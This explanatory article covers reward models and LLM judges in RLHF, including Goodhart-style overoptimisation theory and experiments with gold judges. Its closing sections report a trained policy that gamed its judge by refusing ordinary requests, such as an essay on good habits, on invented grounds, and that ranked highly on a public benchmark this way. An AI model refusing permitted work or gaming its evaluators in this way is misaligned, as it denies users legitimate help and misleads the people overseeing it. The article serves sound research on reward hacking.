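# Reward models as stand-ins for human raters, and what happens when a language model is trained against them

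## What a reward model is and how it replaces a human rater

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers of chatbots and other language models use reward models in place of human raters. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers train a reward model on their choices, and an algorithm adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher. Since about 2023, developers have also used LLM judges for much of the same work. An LLM judge is a large language model asked in ordinary words to grade an answer or pick the better of two. Below, "judge" means either a reward model or an LLM judge, and "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, means the language model being trained, whose answers the judge scores.

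A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Whether people like the resulting answers better has to be tested separately.

### Why developers replace the raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In his 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. He describes a typical delivery as weekly batches over six weeks, with more of the data discarded from the early batches. Comparisons work best when the answers in them come from the policy itself or a closely related model, so a new version of the policy needs new comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 rounds of collection. Lambert observes that many teams new to the method skip human data and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead.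 This is presumably normal for anyone finetuning a small model on a small budget.

LLM judges are now much cheaper than human raters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of LLM judges that takes 19,500 comparisons per run. With a cheap commercial model, a run costs less than $7 and finishes within an hour. The paper estimates that human raters would cost $81,981 and take 100 days, based on published rates of pay and reading speed. That estimate assumes 24 hours of reading a day, so one person reading eight hours a day would need about 300 days.

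Reinforcement learning needs far more ratings than that. A modest run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, needs 512,000 scores, and each step's scores must arrive before the next step can begin. Feng and colleagues timed graduate-level raters, who took 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison. At that pace, one rater would need about thirty working years to score the run.

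Price was not the only factor. Lambert adds, in *Lecture 7* of the course that accompanies the book, that model-made data only became workable at this stage of training once GPT-4-class models existed. *Hybrid Preferences*, a paper from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), points out that human annotators make mistakes too, especially on complex material or outside their expertise, and that language models err in different places.

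### From comparisons to a score

A reward model learns from choices made by human raters. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. Raters sometimes also record how much better it is, but most developers discard this and keep only which answer was chosen. If both answers are wrong, the rater marks the less wrong one, so the chosen answer isn't necessarily good.

Developers usually build the reward model out of an ordinary language model. They add a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a number, then fit it to the choices through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

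P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A gets a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.0, is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Training minimises the loss, which Lambert gives as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the next adjustment is much larger and pulls the two scores together.

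The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73%, so a single score has no unit and no natural zero. A developer can convert a half-point rise into a predicted preference rate of 62%, but the actual rate may differ.

The gap between two scores reflects the share of raters who would choose one answer over the other, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a tidier layout. The best-fitting gap is then 2.9. If only 60% choose a correct answer over one with a factual error, because the rest miss the error, the gap is 0.4. A policy would gain about seven times as much reward from improving the layout as from correcting the fact, even though the reward model was working as designed. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* makes the related criticism that the method reduces preferences to a single number, although they have many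 dimensions, depend on framing and drift even while the rater is labelling.

### Judges that need no fitting

An LLM can be set up as a judge with only a prompt. A widely copied prompt comes from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat evaluation. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, avoid being swayed by the length or order of the answers, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie.

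Other prompts ask the judge to grade a single answer. Some also supply a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular task. Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to work without a clearly checkable answer, such as creative writing. A judge may also write out its reasoning before it decides. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes a model that first samples a chain of reasoning and then a single token that marks the winner. Developers can finetune LLM judges on preference data, much as they fit a reward model. The main difference is then that a reward model outputs a number and a judge outputs text. Lambert notes that LLM judges have tended to score lower than reward models on tests built for reward models.

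A judge's verdict often depends on whether it grades answers singly or compares them in pairs. Feng and colleagues had the same judges do both, then checked how often the two sets of verdicts matched. On an easy set, with answers from six models of very different strength, they matched 78% of the time for GPT-5-Chat and 69% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a hard set, with all six answers from one model, the figures fell to 42% and 33%. The hard set resembles training, where every answer comes from the same policy.

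Older finetuned judges were even more brittle. *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested Prometheus, a judge finetuned to grade single answers, on pairs of answers. Prometheus matched the human label 29% of the time when it compared the two answers directly, and 45% of the time when it graded each one separately and the researchers compared the grades.

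### How the score reaches the policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the language model, called the policy, by having it write a group of answers to one prompt. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This average replaces the critic, a second network that older methods trained to estimate the expected score, according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science. The scores can come from a judge or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer.

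Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without scoring new answers during training. It replaces the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula with the policy's probabilities for the two answers, relative to the starting model's. A judge affects DPO only if it labelled the pairs.

All of these shift the answers away from what the starting model would have written, and the shift is usually measured by KL divergence. To estimate it, researchers sample many answers from the trained policy, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under that policy than under the starting model, and average the results. The unit is the nat; at 1 nat, an answer is typically about 2.7 times more likely than it was under the starting model. Many training runs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to discourage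 large shifts.

### One instrument, two jobs

After training, someone has to check whether the policy improved. The cheap way is to have a judge model score its answers to new prompts, so the same model that provided the training signal, or a very similar one, also measures whether training succeeded.

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argued that evaluation metrics and reward models are the same kind of tool. Both take in a text and output a score for its quality, stand in for human judgement, and pick up accidental features of the data behind them. Researchers have nonetheless treated them as separate fields, and in Gehrmann's count, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one to the other. He also tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with only 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark of hard translation pairs that people had rated.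 It picked the better translation 86% of the time from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% of the time from Chinese into English, against 77%. Nobody had previously included such a metric as a baseline.

The main problem with training against a reward model had already appeared in earlier work on translation and summarisation. Researchers trained systems against metrics that count overlapping words, and some of the systems learned to produce text that scored highly but was not fluent.

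Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and data but not the same judge, because of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a judge adds half a point to any answer in a confident tone, right or wrong. A policy trained to raise that judge's score will tend to learn the confident tone. If the same judge then measures the result, the extra half-point will look like progress, and testing on more prompts won't reveal the error. An error in a judge used only for measurement makes a report somewhat wrong, but when the judge is also used for training, the policy learns to produce answers that trigger the error.

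The natural check is a held-out evaluator, a judge or group of raters that played no part in training. How much it helps depends on whether its errors differ from the training judge's.

### How far judges agree with people

Developers commonly check a judge by its static agreement, which is how often it sides with people on a fixed set of answers that nobody has optimised against it. The figures look poor unless they are compared with how often people agree with each other. Feng and colleagues cite agreement between human raters of 66% in one 2023 set of instruction-following comparisons and 63% in MT-Bench. If raters choose between two options, with no ties, and agree 66% of the time, a judge that always picked the majority's choice would still match a single rater's label only 66 to 78% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. A judge with 70% agreement may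 therefore be close to the highest score possible.

On some tasks, recent LLM judges agree with human raters about as well as the raters agree with each other. Gehrmann gave several LLMs the instructions that human annotators had received for deciding whether an article supports a summary of it. The models matched the human labels 70 to 74% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the human raters, though a model finetuned for the task still did better. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 with a rubric to grade what people had produced together with a chatbot. GPT-5's grades correlated with human grades about as well as the human grades did with one another.

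In the same study, 162 participants each worked with one of six models after reading a page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The description did not change the quality of the work, but it did change what people thought of the model. That effect had shrunk but not disappeared after three tasks. "Human-rated quality" therefore has to mean ratings from people who do not know which model wrote the answer.

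Human raters and language models are both less consistent when two answers are close in quality. Feng and colleagues showed the same pair to two different people, with the order of the answers reversed, and got conflicting verdicts on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair in both orders, its verdicts conflicted on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14% and 44%. The comparison slightly favors the models, because it is easier for a model to agree with itself than for two strangers to agree with each other.

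Small judges can be much worse than this. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 GPT-2 answers from 0 to 100. The models' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were on average 23 and 10 points too high. This is one small study of answers from a very weak model, and the human raters' correlation with each other, 0.97, is suspiciously high for this kind of task, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The more useful finding is that the judges were consistent despite being inaccurate. When each scored the same answer three times, it gave identical scores for 97% and 92% of answers.

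An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic. Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data says that, as a rule of thumb, human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data has low noise and high bias. Random errors by raters largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. If a judge consistently misjudges one kind of answer, however, its errors add up during training.

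A second opinion from another model does not necessarily help either. In Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time. Two judges that each match the human labels 70 to 74% of the time would agree only about 60% of the time if their errors were independent. For them to agree 89% of the time, roughly four fifths of the cases where one judge disagrees with the human label must be cases where the other does too. In some of those cases the label will be wrong and both models right, but the data do not show which. Still, if a language model is trained against one of these judges and measured with the other, the second can't be relied on to catch what the first missed.

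### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of answer that a judge scores much higher than people would. A judge can have a bad one and still do well on average, as Huang and colleagues' experiments show. Auto-J, a judge with 13 billion parameters finetuned on human preferences, chose the better answer in 72% of the pairs in an ordinary human-labelled test, close to GPT-4's 74%. The researchers then gave both judges pairs from LLMBar, a test whose adversarial sections pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. On one of these sections, GPT-4 scored 64% and Auto-J scored 21%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

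Both models date from 2023, and this weakness may have shrunk since, but an overall score can still hide one like it. If pairs like those in LLMBar made up 2% of an ordinary test, they would lower Auto-J's overall score from 72% to 71%. On a test of a thousand pairs, sampling error alone is nearly three points in either direction, so that drop would be too small to detect.

Even 2% may be too low. The answers in a fixed test set come from models that nobody had trained against the judge in question, so they fall into its blind spots only by chance. Gehrmann notes that a judge can track human preferences well on common inputs and diverge from them on rare ones. During training, the policy writes many answers to each prompt, and those the judge scores highly become more likely. Answers in a blind spot get high scores, so their share can grow beyond 2% as training proceeds. This is one reason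 to doubt that a judge's benchmark score predicts how a policy trained against it will turn out.

Static agreement gives a starting level of trust in a judge for answers like those in the test. To learn about the answers that training produces, researchers have to train a policy against a judge, or use one to filter the policy's answers, and then ask people, or the best available substitute, to rate the results. The judge's score will almost always have gone up, since the procedure is meant to raise it. Researchers need to find out whether human-rated quality went up, stayed flat or went down, and how far the training had gone by then.

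## Why choosing by an imperfect score selects its errors: theory

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin and also credits earlier work by Donald Campbell. With reward models, much of the law follows from the arithmetic of picking the highest of several imperfect scores. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to work through.

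### Ordinary noise

Suppose every answer has a true quality, and the judge's score is that quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Given two random answers, this judge would pick the better one 75% of the time, which would be a respectable rate for a real judge.

The judge now picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The variances of quality and error add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of any score. The winning answer's true quality is therefore expected to be 1.25 above that of a typical answer, and the other half of its apparent gain is error.

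Gao and colleagues prove the general version for normally distributed quality and independent normal error:

expected true quality = average quality + (judge score − average judge score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Under this formula, expected true quality always rises with the judge's score. At n = 1,000, the expected score is 4.58 and the expected true quality is 2.29. Noise of this kind makes a developer overstate the gain, but more selection still improves quality.

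Win rates have the same problem. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the best-of-n answer beats a single fresh answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time by the judge's scores. When ties are rare, the win rate comes very close to this limit, which is 94% for n = 16. The win rate would also be 94% if the judge gave every answer a random score. In the example, raters who could see true quality would prefer the chosen answer about 83% of the time.

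### Adding a blind spot

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 falls into a blind spot, with a true quality of −2 but a judge score of +6. Static agreement drops only from 75.0% to 74.9%.

A sample of n answers contains at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If it does, the blind-spot answer almost always wins. If it doesn't, the earlier calculation applies. The expected true quality is then:

- n = 16: 0.984 × 1.25 + 0.016 × (−2) = 1.20
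- n = 100: 0.905 × 1.77 + 0.095 × (−2) = 1.41
- n = 1,000: 0.368 × 2.29 + 0.632 × (−2) = −0.42

| n | Chance of drawing a blind-spot answer | Expected judge score | Expected true quality | True quality with noise only | KL divergence, nats (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.55 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.78 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.48 | −0.42 | 2.29 | 5.91 |

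The judge's score keeps rising while true quality peaks at about 1.43, near n = 70, and drops below the starting model's average at around n = 750. (The figures assume that a blind-spot answer wins whenever it appears. At n = 1,000 an ordinary answer outscores it about 1% of the time, which changes −0.42 to −0.39.)

The last column uses the standard formula for how far best-of-n moves from the starting model:

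KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence comes from ranking all the answers the starting model might write by judge score. If u is the share that score below a given answer, best-of-n makes that answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives the formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can write only two answers, each equally likely, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the sample rarely contains the same one twice, as with most long answers.

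Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats, yet the example's result drops from near its best to worse than with no selection. Training can go wrong in the same way. If a reinforcement-learning run scored 500,000 answers, about 500 of them would be blind-spot answers even if such answers never became more common.

Gao and colleagues discuss these failures using four categories from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). "Regressional" Goodhart is selection for random noise. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches unusual answers for which the judge's usual cues no longer indicate quality. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason true quality eventually fell in their experiments. "Causal" Goodhart involves a cue that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. "Adversarial"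 Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the judge, which Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do.

### Heavy tails and the KL limit

The usual KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close enough to the starting model that the judge can score most of its answers accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

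The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model, but with small probability c/t writes an answer that scores above t. This raises the average score by about c, and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is roughly (c/t) × ln[(c/t) / P(score > t)].

Suppose P(score > t) is 1/t³ under the original model, and the policy has to raise its average score by 10 points by writing more answers that score above t. With t = 1,000, it has to write such answers 1% of the time, up from one in a billion, which gives a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.15 nats. With t = 100,000, it has to write them once in 10,000 answers, and the divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. For comparison, best-of-16 sampling gives a divergence of up to 1.84 nats. If the tail were exponential instead, so that P(score > t) = e^(−t), the same 10-point gain would require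 a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

Nearly all of this policy's answers are the same as before, so its true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Tightening the KL limit doesn't help, because a tight limit caps how much true quality can improve, provided true quality is light-tailed, but doesn't cap the judge's score.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A run that samples 500,000 answers is very unlikely to come across a one-in-a-billion answer unless training moves towards it gradually. Kwa and colleagues expect that the score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together in an ordinary run with a KL penalty.

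They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for text that this model would score exceptionally highly, the best string they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is somewhat reassuring, though light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. An LLM judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed scores.

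Light tails alone are not enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving true quality if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper limit. A blind spot violates the independence condition because its large positive errors fall on bad answers. Independence can also fail when the judge is right on average at every level of quality. In one of their examples, such a judge's scores are noisy only for middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. The very highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, so strict selection no longer finds the best answers.

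The earlier blind-spot example shows that two policies can be about equally far from the starting model in KL divergence yet differ greatly in true quality. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 2/3, this policy moves 3.7 nats from the starting model, about as far as best-of-100. Its judge score is higher, at 4.38 against 3.78, but 46% of its answers come from the blind spot, and its true quality is −0.11, compared with 1.41 for best-of-100. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas the penalised policy also uses their size, so it gives far more probability to an answer with an exceptionally high score. Even at the best β, around 1.1, the penalised policy's true quality is only 0.64.

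This case is invented, and a different blind spot could favour the other method. Still, the case supports Gao and colleagues' warning against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

### Low average error is not enough

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what a judge's low average error guarantees when the judge is used to select answers. They measured the error as ε², the mean squared difference between the judge's score and true quality across the starting model's answers.

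Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so an error that is rare under the starting model can count up to n times as much in the result. In the worst cases, the loss compared with a good alternative policy provably grows as √(n·ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However small ε is, a large enough n can make this loss large.

In the worked example, the blind spot contributes 0.001 × 8² = 0.064 to the mean squared error, while ordinary noise contributes about 1. If a developer removed all the noise and left the blind spot, the judge would pick the better of two random answers 99.8% of the time. Best-of-1,000 would still return a blind-spot answer 63% of the time, and the average true quality of its answers would be −0.07, compared with 3.24 under a perfect judge.

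Choosing n well limits the damage, but Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n is not the best possible method in general. With the best n, its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best method's shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting ε to an eighth would therefore cut the loss to a quarter with best-of-n and to an eighth with the best method. KL-penalised policies can also fail to achieve the faster rate, whatever the penalty.

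No selection method can avoid the problem entirely. For each one, Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss is at least ¼·√(C·ε²), where C measures how much more likely good answers would have to become. If the aim is to match the top 1% of the starting model's answers, C is 100 and the loss can be at least 2.5ε. This matters particularly for small models, which presumably write excellent answers less often and so must rely more on the judge's scores for rare answers to reach a given standard. These are worst-case results, though, and a real judge may do much better.

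### How much optimisation the preference data can support

More preference data should make a reward model safer to optimise against, but earlier theory did not say how much safer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, derive a limit that combines the amount of data with the amount of optimisation:

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

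K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. The K term applies even with unlimited data, because a policy that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). The other term comes from the data's limited coverage. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the current prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, because in this model the data contain no information about any other answer.

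If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a KL budget of about 5.3 nats, roughly best-of-550. Increasing the comparisons tenfold, to 100,000, raises the budget by about 2.3 nats, to 7.6 nats, or roughly best-of-5,400. The ceiling on the gain rises by only about 20%, from 3.3σ to 3.9σ. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with ln(pM).

The result depends on the strong assumptions that true quality is normally distributed and independent from one answer to the next, and that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about their quality. Independence seems the least realistic assumption, since a reward model is only useful because it learns from some answers how to score others. The quantity p partly makes up for this, but Aouad and colleagues call p stylised, and a developer has no obvious way to measure it. The numbers above are therefore illustrative rather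 than recommended settings.

The formula also gives a ceiling and doesn't predict a fall. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to the ceiling by using a reward model that scores each answer at its expected true quality, given the data. Selecting by such a score creates no false gain on average, since the expected score of the chosen answer equals its expected quality. In the noise-only example, halving the judge's scores would produce such a score. Overoptimisation requires a judge whose high scores are wrong on average, and more comparisons help only if they correct those scores.

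To test the formula, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. The square root of ln M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the highest gain at each data size with clean labels, and about 95 to 96% with noisy ones. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model about as well, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. The experiment used no human raters, and it selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

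### The numbers that theory can't supply

The worked example's results depend heavily on how common the blind spot is. If it affected 1 in 10,000 answers instead of 1 in 1,000, best-of-1,000 would still have a true quality of 1.88. If it affected 1 in 100, even best-of-100 would have a true quality of −0.62.

The theory does not determine which of these cases is closest to a real judge, and measuring it directly would take many human ratings. People would have to rate about 30,000 of the starting model's answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one example of a flaw that appears in 1 in 10,000 answers.

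## Experiments in which a stronger model plays the human

Human ratings are too slow to track a policy throughout training, because a detailed curve needs scores for dozens of checkpoints (copies of the policy saved partway through a run). Many researchers therefore use a model in place of the human.

Researchers begin with a large judge, called the gold judge, and treat its scores as the truth. They train a smaller judge on answers the gold judge has labelled, much as a developer trains a reward model on human choices. They then train a policy to raise the smaller judge's score. Every so often, both judges score the policy's answers to prompts it hasn't trained on. If the gold judge's score falls while the smaller judge's score is still rising, the researchers conclude that the policy is overoptimised. They also use this design to test safeguards such as ensembles, which combine several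 reward models.

### The first curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI developed this design. Their gold judge, the model that played the human, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The training judges had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned from up to 90,000 comparisons each. The policy was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters. The team raised the training judge's score either with best-of-n sampling or with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

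Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The gold score starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold judge's scores. Roughly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain shrinks.

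The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 after 4 nats, roughly best-of-150, and return to zero at 16 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

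The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The new points fell close to the predicted curve. The reinforcement-learning formula had no such advance test, because the team already had the full runs when it chose that formula.

### What moved the peak

Larger training judges gave higher peaks. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the judge's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted judges of every size, while β fell as the judges grew. Early gains were therefore nearly the same with a bigger judge, but continued for longer. For example, if α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a similar result for LLM judges, with policies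 hacking the weaker judges within a model family faster.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. After training on 2,000, their average loss on new comparisons was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Going over the same 2,000 four times lowered the loss to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues have since supplied one, a square-root-of-log rule.

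A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the training judge's score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

At a given KL divergence, runs with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold score, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. It also raised the training judge's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two judges' scores. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings. It is still a problem for developers who rely on the penalty to make a judge safer to optimise against, because without a gold judge they don't know when to stop.

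Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. The two methods looked similar when the gold score was plotted against the training judge's score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels partway through. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

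gold score = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Fresh labels therefore add βd ln k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.23. The team did not test this extrapolation, and it can't hold for very large k because the formula fails at short distances.

### Where the gold judge differs from people

The curves measure how far a small reward model departs from a large "gold" one. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation is that the gold model may also depart from what people want, which the experiment can't detect. They add that reward models may be more similar to one another than to a person.

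One of their sample questions, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem on a small scale. With best-of-10, the small training judge picked "A sponge", which the gold judge scored 0.48. With best-of-100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold judge scored −0.34. This is the kind of overoptimisation the experiment is designed to show. But with best-of-30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold judge scored that 0.55, higher than the sponge. Such errors by the gold judge may do little harm when averaged over many questions, but they weaken the conclusion if training steers towards them.

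Some evidence suggests that the basic shape of the curve is the same with human raters. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a simulator of human feedback built from LLM annotators. As policies scored higher with their reward model, their win rate rose and then fell, whether they were trained on real human preferences or simulated ones. The simulator reproduced this pattern only when its annotators varied in their judgements, as people do. This suggests that a gold judge with perfectly consistent labels, like Gao's, may show the decline starting later than it would with human data.

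Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might break down once policies could manipulate a judge. In 2026, a team at Meta and Yale reported an experiment in which this seems to have happened, with a policy of only 8 billion parameters.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring is better to train against than one that scores immediately. Reasoning judges do better on fixed tests, but nobody had systematically compared the two as training signals.

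The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers in whole numbers from 0 to 9, and the team used about 164,000 of these scores to finetune Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate both the gold judge's written reasoning and its score, a step called distillation. They were then trained with GRPO, which mainly fixed malformed outputs.

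The team then used GRPO to train three small policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, against these judges. Runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, and both judges scored checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. Even without human raters, a full run took around 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which served the reasoning judge.

Training against non-reasoning judges produced results much like those of Gao and colleagues. Most policies eventually got the highest possible score, a 9, from the training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell badly. This happened with all three policies and every size of judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. With that judge and the Llama policy, the team also tried four weights of KL penalty, and the gold score fell under all of them.

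With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the training scores again rose to nearly 9, but this time the gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was too weak to produce this result. Its policies' gold scores peaked higher than those of the non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then declined. A developer who saw only the curves for the two larger judges would conclude that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

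The researchers then read more than 100 of the Llama policy's answers. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests on invented grounds and to describe its refusals as the correct response, and it did so consistently in the answers they read. For example, it refused to write an essay on good habits, and the gold judge gave the refusal a high score.

Liu and colleagues had already instructed the gold judge to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor, because earlier trials had produced some. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this one, but the trick still worked. They had no ratings from outside raters, but a baseless refusal is clearly a poor response to an essay request.

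### A high rank on a public benchmark

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which an LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge and prompts were different from those in training, where the judge scored each answer on its own. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%. Among the leading models of 2025, o3 scored 92.4%, DeepSeek-R1 89.2%, Gemini 2.5 85.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.5%. Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model from the same family as the policy, scored 13.8%.

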